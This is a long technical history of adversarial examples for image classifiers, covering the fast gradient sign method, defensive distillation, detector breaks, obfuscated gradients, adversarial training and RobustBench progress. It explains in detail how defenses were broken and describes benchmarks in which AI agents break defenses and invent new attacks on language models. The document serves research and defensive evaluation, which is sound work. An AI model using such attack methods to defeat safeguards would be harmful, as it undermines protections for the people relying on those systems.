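Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. For a small enough change, the loss should therefore be roughly a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient as the weights. They based the one-step recipe given earlier, ε × sign(gradient of the loss), on this reasoning and named it the fast gradient sign method.

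With an ε of 0.25, this single step made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of handwritten digits. A maxout network, a type of neural network then among the best at this task, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On small color photographs, with an ε of 0.1, a similar network misclassified 87.15%.

The digit results used a perturbation with an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, which people can easily see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that each pixel in these images is essentially either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits easily. By the distortion measure of Szegedy and colleagues, the perturbation is about four times as large as those their slower search found for neural networks on the same kind of images.

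The success of such a crude method supports the linear explanation, since one straight step would be a poor way to find scattered pockets of error. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the attack direction, the wrong answers formed a continuous stretch. This counts against the comparison with rational numbers and helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If the direction matters more than the exact position, and different models learn similar weights from similar data, a change that fools one model is likely to shift another's output the same way.

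Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether linearity explained these shared mistakes by giving adversarial examples made for a maxout network to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Random choice among the nine wrong digits would produce agreement about 11% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which is much less linear because it responds strongly only near particular points, agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time, which was lower, as the explanation predicts, but still well above chance. The researchers acknowledged that linearity did not explain every shared mistake.

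Results on RBF networks partly supported the hope, common among security researchers a few years earlier, that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. The RBF network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. Biggio and colleagues' nonlinear support vector machine, which used the same kind of function, also resisted attack better than a linear one but was not secure. However, Goodfellow and colleagues found that strongly nonlinear networks were hard to train and did not generalize well.

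### Why the new method made research cheap

The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient calculation per image. Software that trains neural networks already computes gradients, so a researcher could add the attack with a few lines of code. The earlier search needed many calculations for each value of c, and several values of c for each image. If it took 500 gradients per image, attacking a test set of 10,000 digits would take 5 million calculations instead of 10,000. Goodfellow and colleagues said that the older method required so much computation that it was hard to experiment with training on adversarial examples.

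The data were easy to get too. Lowd and Meek had worked with half a million private emails, and Biggio and colleagues needed real malware and an attack that would leave the files intact. A newcomer to adversarial images needed only a public set of pictures and an ordinary classifier. The ease of getting started helps explain how so many people could take up the subject within a few years, though it doesn't show why they chose it.

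### What the deep learning papers were for

Neither of the two deep learning papers mentions security or cites the earlier research on spam and malware. Szegedy and colleagues, who do not discuss attackers, compare their method to hard-negative mining, in which computer vision researchers collect examples that a model gets wrong and give them more weight in training. They present adversarial examples as a puzzle about how a network that generalizes well to new images can fail on images that look the same as ones it classifies correctly.

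Goodfellow and colleagues use the word "adversary" only for an imaginary opponent who always picks the worst change within the bound. They took adversarial examples as a sign that networks do not really understand their tasks. They also wanted to use adversarial examples for regularization, keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely so that it does better on new data. Training on them lowered their network's error rate on ordinary digits.

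The papers describe a scientific motive. They don't mention dangers from more capable AI, so they support a safety origin no more than a security one. The researchers may have had concerns that they left out, but their work didn't depend on there being a real attacker.

### When the field began

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that the field began in 2014, the date they give for the paper by Szegedy and colleagues. That paper appeared online in December 2013, about three months after the Prague conference, but the earlier date hardly affects their case for dating the field to the spam research of 2004. They say deep learning researchers rediscovered ideas such as attacking a substitute model and taking repeated gradient steps while keeping the input within a bound. Biggio and colleagues had done both in 2013.

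Biggio helped write that paper, so he had a personal stake in who came first, but the dates make a strong case and the equations also support it. The search that Szegedy and colleagues used has the same form as the spammer's problem from 2004. The fast gradient sign method, which does as much damage as possible within a fixed bound, has the same form as the PDF attack.

Gilmer and colleagues instead emphasize that the later work on defenses developed largely apart from the older security research. This is compatible with Biggio and Roli's account, and their complaint about rediscovery even depends on it, since people rediscover things when they have not read the earlier work. Biggio and Roli also agree that the two lines of work had different starting points, one in spam and malware and the other in the effort to interpret networks. The two groups disagree mainly about whether to count these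 lines of work as one field.

To explain the field's growth, which work later papers built on matters more than who was first. Toner and Acharya's citation-based groups contain almost no papers from before 2014, which suggests that later papers built on the deep learning work. If later researchers had relied heavily on the spam and malware papers, more of those should have appeared there, although the keyword search may have missed some that used older terms.

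Biggio and Roli also credit the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks with setting off enormous interest in both computer security and computer vision. Several of the recent papers they criticize for dating the field's start to 2014 came from security researchers.

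## Attack and defense: how security researchers shaped the work

In late 2015, security researchers began studying the adversarial images that deep learning researchers had found. They treated each proposed defense as a claim to refute, which led to a cycle. One group publishes a defense that stops the known attacks. Another group studies how the defense works, then designs and publishes an adaptive attack that breaks it. Other researchers propose defenses that stop the new attack, and the cycle repeats.

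The cycle produced many more defenses than breaks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched about 612,000 papers from ten years of arXiv. Their filters found just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial machine learning, of which 1,652 might concern defenses. They counted only a little over thirty published defenses that later work had broken. The field rarely considers breaking one defense enough for a paper, so attackers have tended to publish breaks of eight, nine, ten or thirteen at once. The *AutoAdvExBench* counts suggest that most defenses never faced a published attempt to break them. The claim in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) that stronger attacks later break most published defenses may therefore be true only of those that someone seriously attacked.

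### Threat models and black-box attacks

Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel, security researchers at Pennsylvania State University, wrote several of the papers that started the cycle of attacks and defenses, some of them with a co-author at the US Army Research Laboratory. They used security examples, such as a driverless car misreading an altered stop sign.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) set out explicit threat models for neural networks. It ranked attackers by goal, from lowering the model's confidence to making it give a particular input a particular wrong label. It also ranked them by knowledge, from someone with the training data and the whole network to someone who has only collected examples of its inputs and outputs. The paper compared some of these levels to attacks in cryptography. For instance, an attacker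 who can submit inputs and see the network's outputs is like a codebreaker who can choose messages and see them encrypted.

Their own attack assumed full knowledge of the network. It computed how much each output would change with each pixel, then altered the few pixels that would do the most to produce a chosen wrong answer. On handwritten digits, it succeeded 97.1% of the time while changing 4.02% of the pixels on average.

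The group then studied attackers who could not see inside the model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) trained substitute networks with 2,000 queries to the target. Later that year, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) used only 800 queries to attack commercial classifiers from Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered inputs. Lowd and Meek's attacks on spam filters had needed far more queries. Goodfellow's part in this work shows that security and deep learning research were already joining in 2016.

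### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was the first defense to go through the whole cycle of attack and defense in public. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) adapted it from a method for shrinking large networks.

The last layer of a classifier turns a raw score for each category, called a logit, into a probability. For category i with score zᵢ, the formula is

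probability of i = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all categories j).

T is the temperature, normally 1. If two categories have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12% at a temperature of 1, but 50.5% and 49.5% at a temperature of 100.

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature.
2. Run the training images through it and record the probabilities it gives, such as 60% for a 7 and 40% for a 1.
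3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using those probabilities as the labels in place of a single correct answer.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 when the second network goes into use.

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that softer labels would stop the network from becoming overconfident and make its output change more gradually around each image. Attacks rely on gradients, so smaller gradients should make attacks harder. In their tests, distillation cut the success rate of their own attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on small color photographs. They also found that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, which they believed explained its success.

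In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that defensive distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method. The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that a slightly modified version of a standard attack broke the defense, succeeding on 96.4% of digits while changing 4.7% of the pixels.

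### How a defense can hide the gradient

The tiny gradients were a sign that the attack no longer had a useful direction to follow, and a classifier with a single input shows why. The classifier takes the brightness of one pixel, x, and computes the score z = 10 × (0.5 − x). It then computes the probability of "cat" as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), so it outputs "cat" when x is below 0.5 and "dog" when x is above. At x = 0.4 the score is 1, the probability of "cat" is 73% and the loss is 0.31. The slope of the loss at that point is about 2.7, so an attacker can infer that brightening the pixel will raise the loss. By x = 0.51 the output is "dog".

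Now suppose a defender multiplies the score by 100. The new classifier gives the same answer as the old one for every x, so it is just as easy to fool. But at x = 0.4 its score is 100, and the probability of "cat" is so close to 1 that a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds it to exactly 1. The loss and its slope are then both 0, so an attack that follows the slope never changes x.

Researchers call this gradient masking. An attacker who knows about it can divide the score by 100 again, or ignore the probability and follow the slope of the score. That slope is −1,000, so the attacker knows to brighten the pixel.

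Defensive distillation worked in much the same way. To give confident answers at a temperature of 100, a network has to learn scores about 100 times larger than usual, and they stay that large when the temperature returns to 1. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the combined size of the scores averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

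They also built a stronger attack, which became a standard test for new defenses. Like the search that Szegedy and colleagues used, it looks for a small change that produces a chosen wrong label. The main difference is what it tries to lower:

(largest score of any other category) − (score of the chosen category).

Once this difference is negative, the network gives the chosen answer. Because the attack works on the raw scores, enlarging them doesn't flatten its gradient. The attack succeeded on every image tested, on both distilled and ordinary networks. The older attack's success rate had fallen from 91% to 0.5% as the temperature rose from 1 to 100, but temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the size of the change the new attack needed.

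Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. Their figures show a little more benefit on color photographs, where the average Euclidean size of the adversarial change rose from 0.33 to 0.60. But spread evenly across the 3,072 values in such an image, a change of 0.60 shifts each value by less than three of the usual 256 brightness levels.

They broke the defense a second time without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples that an ordinary network got wrong with high confidence, and nearly all of these fooled the distilled network too. They could not explain why the fast gradient sign method kept failing against distilled networks even after they shrank the scores. Papernot later extended distillation to deal with its numerical problems, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

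### Ten detectors

Since classifying adversarial examples correctly had proved hard, many researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from seven recent papers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge.

One method trained a classifier of handwritten digits to put adversarial examples in an eleventh category, "adversarial". It caught 98.5% of strong attacks when the attacker was unaware of the detector. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the whole system, looking for changes that would make the classifier choose a particular wrong digit instead of the new category. They succeeded every time, and the average size of the change grew only from 2.05 to 2.26.

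The other detectors did little better. Against attackers who knew the design, five of the ten gave no extra robustness, three gave slightly more, and two helped only on simple data. Six were less effective than believed even against attackers unaware of them. On color photographs, the digit detector had to reject 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of attacks. Testing on handwritten digits, as most of the field did for quick experiments, had made some of these methods look better than they were.

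### The defenses of ICLR 2018

By this time most people proposing a defense tested it against repeated gradient attacks, and some defenses seemed to pass. In February 2018, three months before ICLR met, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses that the conference had accepted. All nine papers claimed or implied robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on what the paper called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defense's design masked the gradient. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, staying within each paper's threat model.

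| Defense | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors wanted to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. But the encoding changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide an attack. Athalye and colleagues got around this by running the defended network as designed but substituting a smooth function for the encoding when they computed the gradient. Under attack, combining the encoding with adversarial training gave lower accuracy than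 adversarial training alone, which kept about 50% at the same bound.

Random resizing and padding defends a model by making its gradients noisy, so an attacker who computes the gradient for one random version of an image learns little about the next. The designers had considered an attack on many versions at once but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the model's accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over random versions.

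PixelDefend uses a second network to clean each image before classifying it. The cleaning computation is so long that the gradient vanishes during backpropagation. But the cleaning barely changes the image, so an attacker can compute the gradient as if that step did nothing. The same method worked against several of the input transformations.

Athalye and colleagues also published a list of symptoms that anyone could check for: a single gradient step beats many small ones, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, an attacker with no limit on the size of the change does not always succeed, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradients miss. The results in the original thermometer encoding paper had already shown the second symptom. Examples transferred from another model cut the defense's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

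The two defenses that did not obfuscate gradients were forms of adversarial training. The version by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on small color photographs, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its claims.

### Rules, tools and venues

Security researchers brought working habits as well as attacks. The most important was to apply Kerckhoffs' principle and test each defense against an attacker who knows how it works. Even security researchers did not always do this; Papernot and colleagues had tested distillation with an attack that predated it.

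Security researchers also made a habit of publishing code with their breaks. Code for the defenses was harder to get at first. Only four of the nine ICLR papers came with complete source code, and Carlini and colleagues recalled in their 2019 guide to evaluation that rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as attacking them. By 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defenses they studied in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, either publicly or on request. Attackers and defenders were often on friendly terms. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) thanks the people whose detectors it attacks for answering questions and sharing code.

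The 2019 guide includes a checklist for researchers, which covers stating a precise threat model, trying adaptive attacks, reporting accuracy on ordinary images, using more than the fast gradient sign method and showing how attack success rises with the size of the change. Carlini and colleagues presented the list as a record of common mistakes, which they would keep updating. They called its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good evaluation and warned that following the list blindly would probably do harm.

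*Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) shows both how the checklist spread and why they worried. A later version of the paper, which proposes a defense, answers the checklist item by item in an appendix. But its answer on the threat model mostly lists what the defense does not contain, such as a detector, and does not specify what the attacker wants or may change. Most of the attacks it presents as adaptive are standard ones.

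Shared software made attacks easier. Papernot, Goodfellow, McDaniel and two others released CleverHans, a library of attacks, in 2016. That year, Carlini and Wagner made the library's version of Papernot's attack fifty times faster and used it in their work on distillation.

The early rounds of attack and defense mostly took place at security meetings. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, published defensive distillation in 2016 and Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack in 2017, and the paper on detectors appeared at the AISec workshop. Security researchers had set many of the rules, but by 2018 much of the work was being written for machine-learning conferences. The nine defenses came from one such conference, and Athalye and colleagues published their attack at another, ICML. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, estimated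 that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were each receiving 50 to 100 submissions on defenses, which would total 150 to 300 a year, though some were probably the same papers resubmitted after rejection.

### Automating the attacker

Evaluating a defense takes skill and patience, but part of the work can be automated. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, runs a fixed set of different attacks that need no tuning, so a defense's designer can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings. It became the standard test for the RobustBench ranking. But the attacks are not adapted to each defense, so a weak defense can still happen to resist all of them.

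*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* proposes a way to test the attacks that researchers use to evaluate defenses. Researchers alter the classification task so that adversarial examples are certain to exist near each image, then run their attack on the altered task. If the attack misses these examples, its failure against the original defense is weak evidence that the defense is robust.

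Such tests did not end the old mistakes. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published Sabre, a defense that filters noise out of images. Carlini broke it in *Cutting through Buggy Adversarial Example Defenses* (2024) by correcting a single line of code.

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can break defenses against adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues started with 1,652 papers that might concern defenses and selected 211 that definitely did, came with code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours' work, often because it needed outdated software. The benchmark uses 51 working implementations from 46 papers. It also includes 24 defenses from a Google self-study course, which are simplified versions of published ones, written to be easy to analyze. An agent succeeds if it cuts a defense's accuracy to less than half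 its normal level.

Their agent works through the steps a human expert would take: get the defended model running, make its gradient usable, try one gradient step, and then try many. In the March 2025 version, the best model on real defenses was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed the four steps on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defenses, respectively. Half of its 40 failures came at the first step, getting someone else's code to run properly. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow software.

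Scores rose quickly. In the version that Carlini and colleagues presented at ICML, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%, although they broke similar shares of the simplified ones (79% and 75%). A combination of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the simplified ones.

These results are for 2025 models, and agents have since begun inventing attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that were given a library of existing attacks on language models and a fixed computing budget. The agents proposed, tested and refined new methods with no human involved, and their methods beat all of the more than thirty existing ones.

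### Progress or churn

The harshest critics of the cycle have been the people who broke the defenses. Carlini expected the 2020 study of thirteen defenses to show that the field had "undeniably" improved since 2018, but he and his co-authors broke all thirteen. They found that the defenses failed for much the same reasons as before. Many of the defenses masked gradients, despite long arguments in their papers that they did not.

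Ten of the thirteen papers had tried an adaptive attack, which Carlini saw as a clear improvement over earlier papers, which often just ran existing attacks and reported that the attacks failed. But the adaptive attacks were too weak, and Carlini blamed incentives as well as the difficulty of the task. Someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish. With so many submissions and so few qualified reviewers, some flawed defenses will get accepted by luck. Carlini also thought that reviewers encouraged sweeping claims by rejecting defenses that worked only against more limited attackers.

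If this account is right, some of the field's growth came from the way conferences choose papers. A defense can be published if nobody has broken it yet, and so can a paper that breaks several defenses. This could keep the number of papers rising without much gain in robustness, whatever the researchers' motives.

Five years later, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still described progress as slow, even on "toy" problems such as small changes to images, and attributed this partly to poor evaluations. It argued that research on large language models was in an even worse position because the problems there are harder to define.

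The failures also taught researchers how to test defenses. Researchers derived the symptoms of masked gradients and the 2019 checklist from broken defenses, and the Google course turned some of those defenses into exercises for students. Breaking a defense also doesn't prove that the idea behind it is worthless. Tramèr and colleagues said that some of the techniques they had defeated might still improve robustness in another form. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), which broke a newer defense, points out that adversarial training revived an idea that others had tried and wrongly dismissed.

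The best defenses have also improved, which is evidence that the work was more than churn. In 2018, the strongest defense that Athalye and colleagues tested on small color photographs kept 47% accuracy under attack. The leading model on RobustBench keeps 73.71% on the same kind of images, at essentially the same perturbation bound and against a tougher set of attacks. That is a substantial gain for a problem on which most proposals failed, and researchers needed adaptive attacks to distinguish it from the 80% that thermometer encoding only appeared to offer.

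## Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against its current state. The people who first tried it mainly wanted to reduce mistakes on ordinary images. It became the standard defense after 2017, when researchers at MIT began training on much stronger attacks. When Athalye and colleagues tested the ICLR defenses in 2018, it was the only kind that held up.

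### Fewer mistakes on ordinary digits

Szegedy and colleagues tried adversarial training in the same 2013 paper that named adversarial examples. They trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, mixing in a pool of adversarial examples and continually replacing a random part of the pool with new ones. The network's error rate on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%. Networks of that size had an error rate of 1.6% with weight decay alone, which penalizes large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The method helped only when they also perturbed the outputs of the network's inner layers and trained the layers above on those perturbed outputs.

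Their search for adversarial examples was slow. With the fast gradient sign method, Goodfellow and colleagues could compute new ones at every training step. They minimized a mixture of two losses:

α × (loss on the ordinary image) + (1 − α) × (loss on the same image after a one-step attack)

They set α to 0.5, so the two losses counted equally. The error rate on ordinary digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, or 10 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test digits. A larger network had an error rate of 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.78% with it. That matched the best result reported on this version of the task.

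The same training cut the error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network still assigned high confidence to its remaining mistakes, 81.4% on average. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise.

### Why one-step attacks were too weak

The 17.9% figure came from the same attack that the network had trained on. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues found that when the perturbation bound was large, networks trained this way had no resistance to an attack that took many smaller steps.

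A one-step attack with a bound of 8 brightness levels moves almost every pixel by exactly 8, up or down, so the network never trains on an image whose pixels have moved by 3 or 5. It can learn to handle the few altered images it trains on while its loss stays high for changes of intermediate size. This matters less at small bounds, because the loss is close to a straight line over short distances and one step lands near where a longer search would.

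*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows how suddenly the failure occurs as the bound grows. On CIFAR-10, the standard set of small color photographs, networks trained on one-step attacks had 74.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at a bound of 2/255 and 61.58% at 4/255. At 8/255 their accuracy under attack fell to 0.00%, although they still classified 84.89% of ordinary photographs correctly. Starting the step from a random point raised robust accuracy at 8/255 to 35.77%, but it still fell to zero at 10/255.

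### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues began by writing down what a robust network should achieve:

choose the parameters θ to minimize the average, over images x with labels y, of [the largest loss(θ, x + δ, y) that any perturbation δ within the bound can cause]

Adversarial training is a min-max problem. The inner part finds the worst perturbation, as an attacker would, and the outer part is ordinary training on the resulting images. The approach comes from robust optimization, an older branch of mathematics for finding decisions that hold up in the worst case.

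For the inner part they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which has these steps:

1. Start from a random point within the bound around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
3. Move each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now further from its original value than the bound allows, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
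5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

Biggio and colleagues had attacked PDF detectors in much the same way in 2013. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let the attack change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels and used seven steps of 2 levels each. The sign of a pixel's slope sets the direction of each step, and the slope's size has no effect. Suppose one pixel has an original value of 100, so the attack may move it anywhere from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 107. If its slope is positive, the step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. A second pixel has an original value of 50, so its limits are 42 and 58, and it starts at 53. If its slope is negative, the step takes it to 51, which the projection leaves unchanged because it is within the limits.

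After the last step, the computer calculates the loss on the altered image and adjusts the network's parameters to lower it, as in ordinary training. This method trains only on altered images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had given original and altered images equal weight.

Adversarial training with PGD works only if PGD comes close to finding the worst perturbation. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but for each image the final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that rare, much worse perturbations could exist.

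The table shows how accurate their trained networks were:

| Test | MNIST, bound 0.3 | CIFAR-10, bound 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One-step attack | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD attack computed on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The strongest attack on MNIST used 100 steps and 20 random restarts, and the one on CIFAR-10 used 20 steps. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

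Large networks did better with adversarial training. A very small network trained against PGD gave the same answer for every digit, although it could learn the task from ordinary images. A robust network has to correctly classify a whole region around each training image, which requires a more complicated boundary between categories.

The paper opens with security concerns, citing driverless cars, face recognition and malware detection. It also gives a scientific reason for the work, which is that models fooled by adversarial examples have not learned the underlying concepts robustly. It does not mention risks from advanced AI, though Mądry later received a grant from a funder concerned with them. Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack their networks.

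### The price of robustness

Each step of the attack needs another gradient calculation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that with the ten-step attacks now common in CIFAR-10 training, each training step takes nine times as much computation.

Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary photographs. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 classified 87.3% of them correctly, while the same design reached 95.2% with ordinary training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or similar design and found that the robust models' accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on average. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, the average loss was 17.5 points. The true loss may be larger, because many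 of the robust models were trained on far more images than the ordinary networks.

One explanation for the loss is that some patterns in images are good clues to the right label but easy for an attacker to change. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) describes adversarial training as a way to make a network rely less on these patterns. The network then also gets less help from them on ordinary images.

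More training images improve both ordinary and robust accuracy. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks two versions of a large network from the same 2020 paper. The version trained only on the 50,000 standard photographs has 85.29% ordinary accuracy and 57.14% robust accuracy. With extra photographs, these rise to 91.10% and 65.87%.

### TRADES and a later variant

In 2019, Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES, a form of adversarial training that lets the designer choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up. It minimizes

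(loss on the ordinary image) + β × (largest change that an allowed perturbation can make to the network's prediction)

The first part rewards correct answers on ordinary images. The second compares the network's predictions before and after the perturbation, without using the correct label. A higher β puts more weight on keeping the prediction stable.

TRADES measures the change in prediction with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat 90% "cat" and 10% "dog", and the worst perturbation changes this to 60% and 40%. The divergence is

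0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.23.

The loss on the ordinary image is −ln(0.9), or about 0.11. With β set to 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the second part is 1.13, so training would mainly push toward making this prediction more stable.

A 2020 variant, adversarial weight perturbation, perturbs the network's parameters as well as its inputs. Each training step first finds the perturbed images, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss on them. It computes the gradient at the shifted parameters and applies it to the original ones. This favors networks whose loss stays low when their parameters change a little, and such networks tend to keep more of their robustness on new images. In the ranking by Croce and colleagues, TRADES has 53.08% robust accuracy. Adding weight perturbation on the same network design raises this to 56.17%,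 with slightly better ordinary accuracy.

### Progress on RobustBench

RobustBench, which began in 2020, ranks defenses by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for them, starting with their score under AutoAttack. Its main CIFAR-10 ranking uses the same 8/255 bound as the 2017 paper. The table sets the 2017 result beside later ones from the ranking:

| Year | Main change | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
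|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training against PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabeled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network with extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Images from a better image generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Better balance of network size and data, more computing | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2017 figure comes from a weaker test than the others, so the real improvement is probably a little larger than 28 points. Much of the improvement came from more data and larger networks. The 2024 model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was trained on 500 million samples, including 300 million distinct synthetic images.

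In May 2026 that model still held the record. When Bunzel studied the ranking for a paper published in July 2026, its newest CIFAR-10 models dated from 2024. The ranking may have stalled because nobody could do better or because fewer people were trying.

Hidden gradients are still a problem, as the nearest challenger shows. Amini and colleagues added a filter to the inner layers of adversarially trained networks. The filter replaces any value close to its usual average with the average itself, which should remove small changes that an attacker could exploit. It raised the record-holder's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. Amini and colleagues acknowledged that the filter masks gradients, but argued that the improvement also held up against black-box and adaptive attacks. The ranking now lists the filtered network at 73.10%, below the unfiltered one. The five other filtered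 networks it lists also score below the original.

Scores for adversarial training without such additions have held up much better. The stronger attacks in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) lowered one leading network's score only from 70.70% to 70.56%.

### A contest for machine-learning researchers

RobustBench turned a security problem into one that any group good at training networks could work on. It fixes the data, the bound and the basic attack, so a group can enter without designing an attack or knowing how criminals behave. Croce and colleagues accept only defenses that give usable gradients, contain no randomness and do not run a search while classifying an image. These rules exclude many of the designs that had produced misleading results in earlier tests. Groups have entered with new network designs, activation functions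 and ways to generate training images, all ordinary machine learning work.

Of the 75 defended CIFAR-10 models in the main list, 36 come from papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Another 12 come from other conferences and journals, mostly in computer vision, and 27 from preprints or code releases. None comes from a paper listed at a security conference. Publication venue is only a rough guide to researchers' backgrounds, because security researchers also publish at machine-learning conferences. But these counts suggest that by this stage much of the work on defenses no longer depended on the security field.

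Croce and colleagues justify the ranking with six uses for this kind of robustness. Security is one, and the others include making networks easier to interpret, adapting them to new tasks and making image generators more stable to train.

The ranking cannot have caused the surge in papers that began around 2017, because it did not exist yet. The 2017 paper may have had a similar effect earlier, since it gave researchers a public challenge and a score to beat.

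### How much robustness is left to gain

Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks to learn how robustness depends on scale. They fitted the loss with formulas such as

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training samples, and the other letters are constants that they estimated (α and β here are unrelated to those in the earlier formulas). The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E remains. They also modeled how the quality of synthetic images affects the result.

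They predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. Their record-setting network needed a little over 10²¹, about a billion times fewer.

To find out why there was a limit, GPT-4 and three members of the team labeled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the network. The people chose the correct label about 64% of the time. If they also labeled correctly all 7,371 images that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

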